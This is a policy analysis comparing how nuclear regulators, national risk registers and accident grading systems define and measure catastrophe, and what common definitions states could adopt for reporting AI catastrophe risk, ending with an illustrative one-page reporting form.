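Nuclear regulators have few accidents to count, so they calculate risk from models of how a plant could fail. This method, probabilistic safety assessment, has three levels. The first estimates how often an accident would damage the reactor core, the second how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape, and the third how much harm the release would do to people and the environment. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises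 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's latest survey, which more than twenty national organisations answered.

They find "strong convergence" in practice. Countries typically aim to limit core damage to about once in 100,000 reactor-years and large releases to about once in a million. The table gives some criteria for existing plants.

| Country | Core damage per reactor-year | Large release per reactor-year | What counts as a large release |
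|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 100 terabecquerels (TBq) of caesium-137 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 TBq of caesium-137 |
| Czech Republic (operator's criteria) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | More than 1% of the caesium-137, within 10 hours of fuel damage |
| Sweden (operators' criteria) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | More than 0.1% of the core's contents |
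| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Described in words, with no quantity |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. Suppose a core contains 200,000 TBq of caesium-137, roughly what a large reactor might hold. An accident that releases 1,000 TBq is ten times the Finnish and Japanese threshold, but only half the Czech operator's threshold of 1% of the core's caesium-137. A release of 3,000 TBq would exceed that 1%, but would still fall outside the Czech definition if it began 12 hours after the fuel damage. The Czech and Finnish frequencies differ by a factor of 20, and nobody can tell from the frequencies alone how much of that gap reflects a stricter attitude to risk.

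Some nuclear regulators count only releases within a set time, generally 24 hours, while others set no time limit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Probabilistic risk criteria and safety goals* (2009) recommends checking whether some existing assessments considered accidents that develop slowly. This is similar to the 30-day problem, but nuclear regulators have not agreed on a common time limit.

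Even specialists can mix up definitions. In the summary by Gordon and colleagues, a table defines a large release in Canada as one that requires temporary evacuation, but the footnote defines it as one that requires long-term relocation. The footnote is more likely to be right, because temporary evacuation is also Canada's test for a small release.

Definitions of "core damage" vary between countries, as do definitions of "large release". The standard American definition requires severe damage to a large fraction of the core. Canadian reactors hold their fuel in hundreds of separate tubes, so an accident can destroy the fuel in one tube without causing what Canada's regulator calls significant core degradation. Some countries instead measure fuel damage, which also includes damage to spent fuel in storage pools.

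Risk figures also differ in which causes they cover. France has two figures for core damage at new nuclear plants. The limit of 1 in 100,000 covers human and technical failures and hazards such as earthquakes, but not malicious acts. The objective of 1 in a million covers only accidents that start inside the plant. Because the objective covers fewer kinds of accident, the tenfold difference between the figures doesn't show how much stricter it is.

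Countries also use their numbers for different purposes. The Dutch figure of 1 in a million is a limit, while the American 1 in 10,000 is an objective. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Germany has therefore regulated reactors for decades without a figure to compare with its neighbours'. That is a fair argument that governments don't need one to keep people safe, but it doesn't help neighbouring countries judge how dangerous German reactors are.

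A few countries set criteria for deaths from nuclear accidents, but even these can be hard to compare because countries may count different deaths. In the Netherlands, the yearly chance of an accident that kills n people off site, where n is more than 10, must stay below 0.001 divided by n squared, which is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths. The British regulator wants every new site to keep the risk of 100 deaths below 1 in 100,000 a year, and generally stops pressing for improvements once it falls below 1 in 10 million. The Dutch limit thus looks 100 times stricter than the British minimum standard, but it counts only deaths from the direct effects of high radiation doses, while the British target includes people who die of cancer years later. If an accident spread a low dose over a large city, the British target could therefore count hundreds of deaths that the Dutch limit leaves out.

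### Several reactors on one site

Core damage criteria apply to each reactor because engineers have usually assessed reactors one at a time. The resulting figures don't measure the chance that several reactors at the same plant will melt down in one event. This happened in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three of its six reactors melted down.

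Two sites can report the same core damage frequency per reactor-year and still face different risks. Suppose each site has six reactors, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. At the first site the reactors fail independently, so the chance that at least one suffers core damage in a given year is about 6 in 100,000. At the second site the only danger is a flood that would disable all six together. The chance of any core damage there is 1 in 100,000 a year, but all six cores would be damaged and emergency crews would have to deal with them at once.

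Nuclear regulators can add a risk figure for the whole site, but not all do. Britain calculates the risk of death for the site. South Korea applies its limits to each reactor separately, at 1 in 2 million a year for early death and 1 in a million a year for later death. If eight reactors on one site each just met the limit for later death, a person living nearby could face a risk of up to 8 in a million a year.

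New designs will make this more pressing. Gordon and colleagues mention small modular reactors, several of which may share a site. If 12 small reactors replace one large one and each meets the same limit, accidents could become up to 12 times as frequent, though each would involve less fuel.

### What national risk registers call catastrophic

National risk registers like the UK's are the closest precedent for what governments would have to do for AI, because many entries are events that have never happened in the country concerned, and officials have to rely partly on expert judgement.

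The table compares the British risk register of 2025, the Dutch national risk analysis of 2022 and the crisis scenarios that Norway's civil protection directorate published in 2019. The last row shows how an imaginary disaster that kills 500 people and has a 3% chance of happening in five years would score on each country's scale for deaths.

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
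| Top impact level | More than 1,000 deaths | More than 10,000 deaths | More than 300 deaths |
| Period for likelihood | Five years, or two for attacks | Five years | 100 years |
| The imaginary disaster | Impact 4 out of 5, likelihood 3% | Impact 3 out of 5, likelihood 3% | Impact 5 out of 5, likelihood 46% |

The Dutch threshold for the top level is ten times as many deaths as the British one, although the Netherlands has about a quarter of Britain's population. Norway's 46% is equivalent to the 3% in the other two columns if the yearly risk stays constant, because it covers a longer period. Readers who saw the three entries side by side would probably think Norway faced a much higher risk.

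Britain's use of two periods means that some likelihoods within its own register aren't directly comparable. Officials would score an AI-assisted terrorist attack over two years and an accidental loss of control over five. If each had a 1% likelihood, they would sit in the same row, but at a constant rate the attack would have about a 2.5% chance of happening over five years.

The top category on all three scales also has no upper limit. On the British scale, a disaster that kills 1,100 people and one that kills a million both score 5 for deaths. That works for planning hospital beds and mortuaries, which either disaster would overwhelm, but not for comparing AI risks, because much of the disagreement is about how far deaths would exceed the last threshold.

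*National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, by the Zurich security research centre CSS, compared how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assessed five dangers that cross borders: power shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. The countries' exposure to these dangers is correlated, yet their estimates of likelihood and impact differed noticeably. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between countries, such as better hospitals or a sturdier power grid. But each government also writes its own scenario. Two governments that agree completely about pandemics could therefore publish different scores if one assessed a mild pandemic and the other a severe one, which is less likely but deadlier.

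In November 2009, EU member states asked the Commission for guidelines that would make their national risk assessments more comparable. The 2010 guidelines asked countries to include at least those hazards with a yearly probability of 1% or more and significant potential effects, with benchmarks of more than 50 people affected and costs above €100 million. Later EU law required governments to send the Commission summaries of their assessments, but they could still choose their own impact levels and periods, which the table shows.

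Governments have little reason to give up their own national risk scales. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018), a review of twenty member countries, describes these assessments as support for each country's decisions about managing risk. A Norwegian planner choosing between flood defences and vaccine stocks needs Norwegian risks on one scale, but gains nothing if the Netherlands uses the same scale.

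None of these editions appears to score frontier AI as its own hazard. The British government covers AI in its separate analysis of chronic risks, which doesn't place it on the likelihood and impact matrix. The Dutch and Norwegian editions came out before ChatGPT, so they can't show how officials there would rate AI now. If Britain added a loss-of-control scenario, officials would have to choose a "reasonable worst case", as they do for other risks, and people disagree about what that would be for AI.

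### Official grades for accidents

Some governments grade accidents after they happen. In 2007, China's State Council set four grades for workplace and industrial accidents, based on deaths, serious injuries and direct economic losses. An accident gets the highest grade it reaches on any of the three measures.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more |
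| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 to 100 million yuan |
| Relatively large | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 to 50 million yuan |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Less than 10 million yuan |

The grade determines who investigates. The State Council, or a department it authorises, handles the top grade, and provincial, city and county governments handle the other three.

An accident that kills 40 people falls in China's top grade but is too small to meet California's definition of a catastrophe. The financial thresholds differ much more, since China's is 100 million yuan (about $14 million), roughly a seventieth of California's $1 billion. China's top grade treats 100 serious injuries as equivalent to 30 deaths, so it counts a serious injury as about 0.3 of a death. European railways count it as 0.1 of a death, and California in effect counts it as a full death.

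China also requires officials to report changes in the number of dead and injured for only 30 days after most accidents, and seven days after road accidents and fires. The regulations exclude nuclear facility accidents and pollution accidents, and they weren't written for terrorist attacks. They give Chinese officials a familiar set of numbers for defining an AI catastrophe, but an AI-assisted attack would need a separate rule.

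Countries can rate the same event differently even when they use the same scale. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, and the country where an accident happens assigns the level. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4. While that rating stood, France's nuclear regulator publicly put the accident at 6. Japan then raised its rating to 5 and, a month after the tsunami, to 7. Better measurements explain much of the change, but a government that rates its own accident also has an interest in the result. Chernobyl is also rated 7, the highest level, although it released several times as much radioactive material as Fukushima.

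### What carries over to AI

Road statisticians could test their correction factors because tens of thousands of people died on European roads every year. Portugal counted the same year's deaths in two ways, which showed that its factor was wrong. Nobody can test a factor for AI catastrophes this way. The nearest substitute is to ask the same experts for the probabilities of a smaller and a larger disaster and use the ratio between them. That ratio would describe the experts' beliefs, and the tournament's forecasters gave very different ratios for 2030 and 2100.

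Nuclear risk figures can be checked against a few accidents. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, about two and a half times the American objective. Most of these reactors were old designs, so the record provides little evidence about whether a new one achieves 1 in 100,000. The world's roughly 440 reactors would take more than 200 years to accumulate 100,000 reactor-years.

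Nuclear analysts know how often pumps, valves and generators fail, because plants test thousands of them, and they can combine these rates to estimate how often everything would fail at once. An AI developer can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but the risk of a catastrophe also depends on what attackers do, and they will change their methods when a safeguard stops them. A national AI risk estimate will therefore rely much more on judgement than a core damage frequency does.

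Counting conventions carry over best to AI risk because they don't depend on evidence. Examples include counting only deaths within 30 days and treating a serious injury as a tenth of a death. Countries can adopt such rules before the first catastrophe, though 30 days would be too short for a pandemic. Dutch risk analysts have counted premature deaths up to 20 years after a disaster, which suits slow harm better but means waiting 20 years for the final toll.

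Governments could also test a definition on invented cases. Officials in ten countries could read the same 20 descriptions of AI incidents and decide which were catastrophes. Where they disagreed, they would find the ambiguous words in the definition without waiting for a real incident. This would test only whether people read the definition the same way, not how likely any of the incidents is.

The railway ceilings are the least applicable to AI because they depend on a long record of harm and a steady relationship between traffic and accidents. AI has neither, and there is no unit of AI use as simple as a train-kilometre.

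Agreement can also take decades. According to the British minister, the 30-day rule dates from 1968, and Spain began counting deaths by it only after 2010. Road safety officials could wait that long because they had correction factors to use in the meantime.

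## Which common definition could states adopt?

States have five main options. They could agree on one catastrophe threshold, report the risk at several fixed severity levels, publish a whole F-N curve, or report expected harm per year. They could also share capability thresholds instead of a common risk figure. Several fixed levels look like the best choice for comparing countries, because they require only a few estimates and still show where two countries' risks differ.

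### One shared threshold

A single threshold is the easiest to explain. Every government would publish one number for the same event, and newspapers could list the numbers. Three American states already share a threshold of more than 50 people, which other governments could copy.

A low threshold would let states check their estimates against events sooner. If AI incidents that kill more than 50 people happen on average once in 20 years, and the tail exponent is 0.5, incidents that kill more than a million happen about once in 2,800 years, which is too rare for anyone to check the estimate against experience. A high threshold is closer to what most people mean by "catastrophe", and it directs attention to disasters from which a country might never recover.

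Two countries' risk curves can cross, so the choice of a single threshold can determine which country looks worse. Experts also seem to dislike single thresholds. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A single risk threshold for unacceptable risks averaged −0.67, the third-lowest score of 98 statements, while different risk thresholds for different types of harm averaged 1.22. This evidence is indirect because the experts were rating limits on acceptable risk, not definitions of catastrophe.

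Supporters can fairly reply that, as a first step, one comparable number per country is better than none, and that governments can add more later. If states can agree on only one threshold, 1,000 deaths would be a sensible compromise. Very few terrorist attacks or industrial accidents have killed that many people, but the records of past attacks include some that did, so estimates for misuse could draw on some data.

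### Several fixed levels side by side

States could instead report the probabilities of an incident that kills more than 50 people, more than 1,000 and more than a million. Suppose State A's figures for the next five years are 3.9%, 1% and 0.2%, and State B's are 1%, 0.9% and 0.8%. A is about four times as likely as B to have an incident that kills more than 50 people, but B is four times as likely to have one that kills more than a million. A single threshold would hide at least one of these differences. B's figures also barely fall as the threshold rises, which suggests that its officials mainly fear loss of control.

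Many regulators in other fields already set one limit for the risk that an individual dies and another for the risk that a single event kills a group, according to Koessler and colleagues.

Fixed levels also let readers estimate a range for thresholds that nobody reported. Any incident that kills more than 100,000 people also kills more than 1,000, and any that kills more than a million also kills more than 100,000. State A's probability at 100,000 deaths must therefore lie between 0.2% and 1%, whether or not its curve follows a power law. Above the top level, the range is much less informative, since any probability from zero to 0.2% for a billion deaths would fit A's figures. The top level should therefore be high enough to cover the disasters that people argue about most, and states could add a fourth level at a tenth of humanity.

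Each level should mean "more than" a given number. Bands such as "1,000 to 10,000" can leave gaps, as the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues found with financial losses. "More than" levels avoid these gaps. They also allow a simple consistency check, because the probability of exceeding a higher number of deaths can't be greater than the probability of exceeding a lower one.

The main objection is that officials would struggle to defend even one number, and this option requires three or four. The estimate for a million deaths would rest almost entirely on judgement, but it might seem as solid as the better-supported figures in the same table. Experts are also lukewarm about numerical thresholds in general. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the statement that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges received an average score of only 0.62, and almost a third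 of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

A government can address this by giving a range for each level, to show readers how much less it knows about the largest disasters. If it left out the top level, the table would look more reliable, but readers would learn nothing about the disasters they fear most.

Countries with few analysts could also save effort with the "severity-first" approach that Gasiola and colleagues describe for the EU AI Act. A regulator would first rank AI systems by how severe their harm could be, then estimate probabilities only for those above a certain severity. A national report using this approach would start with the worst scenarios and add smaller ones when staff have time.

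### The whole curve

If governments published F-N curves, they would not have to agree on death-toll thresholds. Each state could read another's risk at any threshold it chose and see at which death toll the two curves cross.

For AI, a curve would suggest knowledge that nobody has. State A's officials estimated its risk only at 1,000 deaths and at a million, so they would have to choose the curve's shape in between. A straight line on logarithmic axes gives 0.34% at 100,000 deaths, but readers of the chart might not realise that the officials had interpolated that number from the other two estimates.

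Officials could draw a band of possible curves, as Kaplan and Garrick wanted, and base the part for misuse on records of past attacks, at least up to a few thousand deaths. Both are good ideas, but a curve for AI that showed the uncertainty accurately would then consist of a few estimated points with a wide band around them, which is nearly the same as several fixed levels with ranges. States could start with the levels and join them into a curve if the evidence improves. Anyone who publishes a curve before then should mark which points officials estimated and which they filled in.

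### Expected harm per year

A major advantage of expected harm is that it can be added across risks, even when they have common causes, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice. Probabilities of catastrophe can't simply be added in that case. A country that expects 30 deaths a year from AI-assisted cyberattacks and 50 from AI-assisted biological attacks expects 80 in total, even if the same model is behind both. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit lets people compare cyber risk with biological risk and spend safety money consistently.

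A detailed attempt to calculate expected harm from AI is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026. They wanted to compare companies' differently worded thresholds by translating them into harm per year. Their method has four steps:

1. For each type of attack, multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h).
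2. Do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it.
3. Subtract the harm without AI, called the baseline, and add up the differences for all types of attack.
4. Multiply the result by a factor (s) for how the company releases the model.

In symbols:

Added harm = s × Σ [(N × P × h) with AI − (N × P × h) without AI]

They applied this to cyberattacks, starting with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, which they divided among ten types of attack. One type is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. In their model, there are 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI, and 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion. They assumed that AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, costing another $19.2 billion.

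A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm across all ten types if it were available to the general public. This is on top of the $500 billion baseline and counts only the attempts that AI adds, so it leaves out any help that AI gives to existing criminals. For example, if the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts also rose from 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

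The table shows how the total changes with the way the company releases the model. The last column uses the baseline's 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Who can use the model | Release factor | Added cyber harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
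| The public, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative. They chose the release factors without measurements, and they adjusted their figures for the ten types of attack so that the costs add up to $500 billion, so each type's share is an assumption. Their total uses a 60% success rate for AI-assisted attacks on large companies, which comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, but they also get an estimate of 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage.

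They argue most firmly that a publicly available model of this kind would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, even at the bottom of the tenfold range. They took the $1 billion threshold from California's SB 53, and admit that it applies to single incidents while their figure is a yearly total. About 73% of that total, or $49.65 billion, comes from phishing and other simple attacks, each of which causes far less than $1 billion of harm.

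The calculation ignores that defenders will use AI too. If their AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from these simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above $1 billion but less than half the published figure.

The total also depends little on how well a model performs in attack tests. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, which lowers the estimate only to $55.9 billion. A model that never completed it would still get an estimate of $49.9 billion. If governments used this method, a country whose best model failed every attempt would report almost three-quarters as much harm as one with Mythos Preview.

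#### What an average can hide

Gasiola and colleagues object that expected harm can make an extreme but unlikely harm look like a minimal risk. In the cyber model, for example, the most damaging type of attack compromises systems on a national scale and costs $10 billion each time. Under the model's assumptions, AI adds one successful attack of this type about every 4,200 years, or $2.4 million in expected harm a year. If these attacks became 100 times as frequent, one would happen about every 42 years, but total expected harm would rise only from $67.9 billion to $68.1 billion.

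One guess about the probability of extinction can also outweigh everything else in an average such as expected deaths per year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that all 8 billion people die adds 8,000 expected deaths a year. An official who changes that guess to one in 10 million cuts the national figure by 7,200 without making anyone safer.

Publishing expected harm together with the probabilities of large losses would work well. Expected harm is useful for deciding how much to spend on cyber defence, where small attacks cause most of the damage, but it can't be the only figure when the subject is catastrophe.

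#### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues also tried their method on biological weapons but decided that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. Cyber analysts can check their assumptions against reports of real break-ins. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check assumptions about the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm in the same way.

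An attack of this kind has to succeed at several stages, from planning to release, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If four stages each have a 50% chance and a fifth has a 1% chance, the attack succeeds about 0.06% of the time. Even if AI made the four easier stages certain to succeed, the overall chance would be only 1%. AI seems to help most with the stages that depend on information, while physical work and practical skill still hold attackers back. But according to the paper, new tools and laboratory automation are weakening those barriers, and attackers may have several ways around some of them.

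Experiments haven't settled how much AI helps overall. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with the AI models of the time and plans made with only the internet. In later trials by Anthropic, people scored 1.82 times as high with one model and 1.97 times as high with its successor, but the samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals.

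Experts could still estimate each stage, as Anterola and colleagues want. But for now, an international table of expected harm would have a blank or a guess for one of the most feared risks.

### Shared capability thresholds

The fifth option is for states to agree on which abilities make a model dangerous, test for them in the same way, and require safeguards for any model that has them. They would stop looking for a common risk figure. This would build on what companies already do, since existing thresholds are mostly qualitative or based on capabilities (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

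Capabilities are much easier to measure than risk, partly because of the lack of past incidents. Another reason, Koessler and colleagues point out, is that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

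The Frontier Model Forum similarly calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used to train a model. The Forum represents the companies whose models would face these thresholds, so its preference might be suspect. But outsiders can also run capability tests, including governments, according to the OECD.

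Some experts at a discussion described by the OECD were wary of copying the precise probabilities used in aviation and nuclear power, because frontier AI keeps changing and has so many uses. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Participants also warned that a numerical limit can hide a value judgement about how much safety is enough. They are right, but a capability threshold also hides one, because somebody has to decide which abilities are too dangerous.

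#### How a shared threshold could work

The two model releases of April 2026 make a good case for shared capability thresholds. When GPT-5.5 did well in cyber tests, OpenAI classified it as "High" under its own policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose that every company add safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. Both models would have met this threshold, and applying it would not have required anyone to estimate a probability.

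The definition has to include the computing budget, because models complete more of the attack when they can use more computing power. The number of trials also matters, because two successes in ten attempts could mean a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Two governments that tested the same model with different budgets or numbers of trials might therefore disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

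They suggest another shared threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They estimate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as that trend.

#### What 166 experts thought

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* found support for both kinds of threshold in September and October 2024. Averages again run from −2 to 2.

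| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds difficult | 1.23 |
| The limits of model tests make capability thresholds difficult | 1.21 |
| Whether risk thresholds should be strict rules for deployment | 0.00 |

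The experts supported risk thresholds almost as much as capability thresholds, and worried about equally about the problems of measuring each. Their answers therefore don't support dropping risk figures, though the neutral score on strict rules is a reason to use them cautiously.

The survey can't show what most governments would accept. Of the respondents who gave a country, 61% were in the United States, Britain or France. Only 166 of the 379 people invited took part, and some of those skipped questions. The researchers acknowledge that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and may have implied that they are.

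#### Equal capabilities, unequal risks

States that share a capability threshold may still face very different risks, because capabilities are only one source of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds often neglect other sources, such as who the attackers are. Koessler and colleagues add that companies may unintentionally set thresholds for different abilities at different levels of risk. A model that crosses a threshold for persuasion could be much less dangerous than a model that crosses one for autonomous action. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after its release.

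The cyber estimates show how large the difference could be. Suppose State A and State B each have one model that crosses the same cyber threshold, but A's company publishes the weights and B's company sells access only to vetted customers. Both governments would report the same result. Anterola and colleagues' estimates put the added harm at $135.8 billion a year for A's model and $0.32 billion for B's, a more than 400-fold difference. They guessed the release factors behind this comparison, but the two kinds of release are unlikely to be equally risky.

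Defenders of capability thresholds can reasonably reply that the thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards, not to rank countries. States could adopt some shared capability thresholds without waiting for reliable risk estimates, but comparing how much danger different countries face would still require those estimates.

The two kinds of threshold would fit together better if companies based capability thresholds on risk thresholds. On average, private-sector respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* were neutral about this (−0.08), while other respondents were mildly in favour (0.70).

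### A one-page reporting form

States could combine these options on a single page. The form below shows invented entries for an imaginary State A. It uses three fixed severity levels for the main figures and includes the information readers need to convert them.

| Chance of at least one incident | More than 50 deaths | More than 1,000 deaths | More than a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.4% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
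| 2028 | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 2029 | 0.8% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 2031 | 1.2% | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| All five years | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Plausible range for all five years | 1–10% | 0.2–4% | 0.01–1% |

Each yearly figure is conditional on no such incident having happened earlier in the period. The rest of the form defines what the figures mean, and its last column explains what a reader can do if a state leaves an entry blank.

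| Field | State A's entry | If it is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths within a year of the start of the incident | No formula can supply it |
| One incident | All deaths that trace back to the same release of a weapon, software flaw or set of instructions | No formula can supply it |
| Victims | Anywhere in the world | No formula can supply it |
| Causes | Weapons, cyberattacks, accidents, loss of control and "other" | No formula can supply it |
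| Baseline | Only incidents that would not have happened without one of these models | No formula can supply it |
| Safeguards | Those in force on 1 January 2027 | No formula can supply it |
| Models | 25 built in State A: five already in use and 20 expected by the end of 2031 | No formula can supply it |
| Exposure | From the start of training, including internal use and stolen or open copies | No formula can supply it |
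| Type of estimate | Median of an expert panel in December 2026 | No formula can supply it |
| Shared causes | Half of each model's risk comes from something that would affect all 25 | Readers can calculate a range |
| Average deaths in incidents that kill more than a million | 20 million | Readers can calculate a minimum |
| Capability thresholds crossed | Cyber: two models, one with open weights. Biology: none | Outsiders can test the released models |

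Suppose that State C reports a 0.1% risk per model of an incident with more than 1,000 deaths over the same five years. State A's 1% looks ten times worse, but it covers 25 models. Half of each model's risk is shared, so for N models the chance per model (p) follows from the total (P):

p = 2 × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/(N + 1))]

With a total risk of 1% across 25 models, A's risk per model is about 0.08%, so its models are slightly less dangerous on average than C's. If A had left the entry for shared causes blank, readers would know only that the risk per model was between 0.04% (if the models were independent) and 1% (if they all failed together).

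Readers could convert A's figures into other units as well.

| Unit that another state uses | Calculation | State A's figure |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 deaths, 2031 only | Read it from the form | 0.30% |
| More than 1,000 deaths, 2027 to 2029 | 1 − (0.999 × 0.9985 × 0.998) | 0.45% |
| More than 100,000 deaths, all five years | Between the levels above and below | 0.2% to 1% |
| Expected deaths per year from incidents that kill more than a million | 0.2% × 20 million ÷ 5 | 8,000 |

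### What no formula can supply afterwards

If State A had counted only deaths within its borders, nobody could work out the worldwide figure without knowing where the other victims would be. If an estimate covered only misuse, nobody could adjust it to include loss of control, because that risk could be tiny or larger than the misuse risk. Extending figures that stop in 2031 to 2040 would also require a new forecast of how the danger will change.

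The event needs a precise description. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast with a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that it rains on 40% of days like this one, that it will rain for 40% of the day, or that it will rain over 40% of the area. No calculation can show which one the forecaster meant. An AI risk of 0.001% is just as unclear unless readers know whether it refers to one conversation with a model or to a year of use by everyone.

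States also need to use the same list of causes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) argues that a comparable system for identifying risks is an important foundation for governing them. This is difficult because categories can overlap. The paper's own list has one category for misuse and crime and another for catastrophic and existential risks, so a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help could go in either. If A put it under misuse and B under catastrophe, their totals might match while their figures for each category differed.

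The entry for the type of estimate is easy to overlook. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so an official who counts only past events could report a risk of zero, while another might report a cautious upper limit. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the type of estimate that gives them a lower risk rating. A government could do the same. They suggest requiring estimates under more than one interpretation of probability. On a national form, that might mean a central estimate and a cautious one, both labelled.

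When one of these entries is missing, the only remedy is to ask the state for a new estimate.
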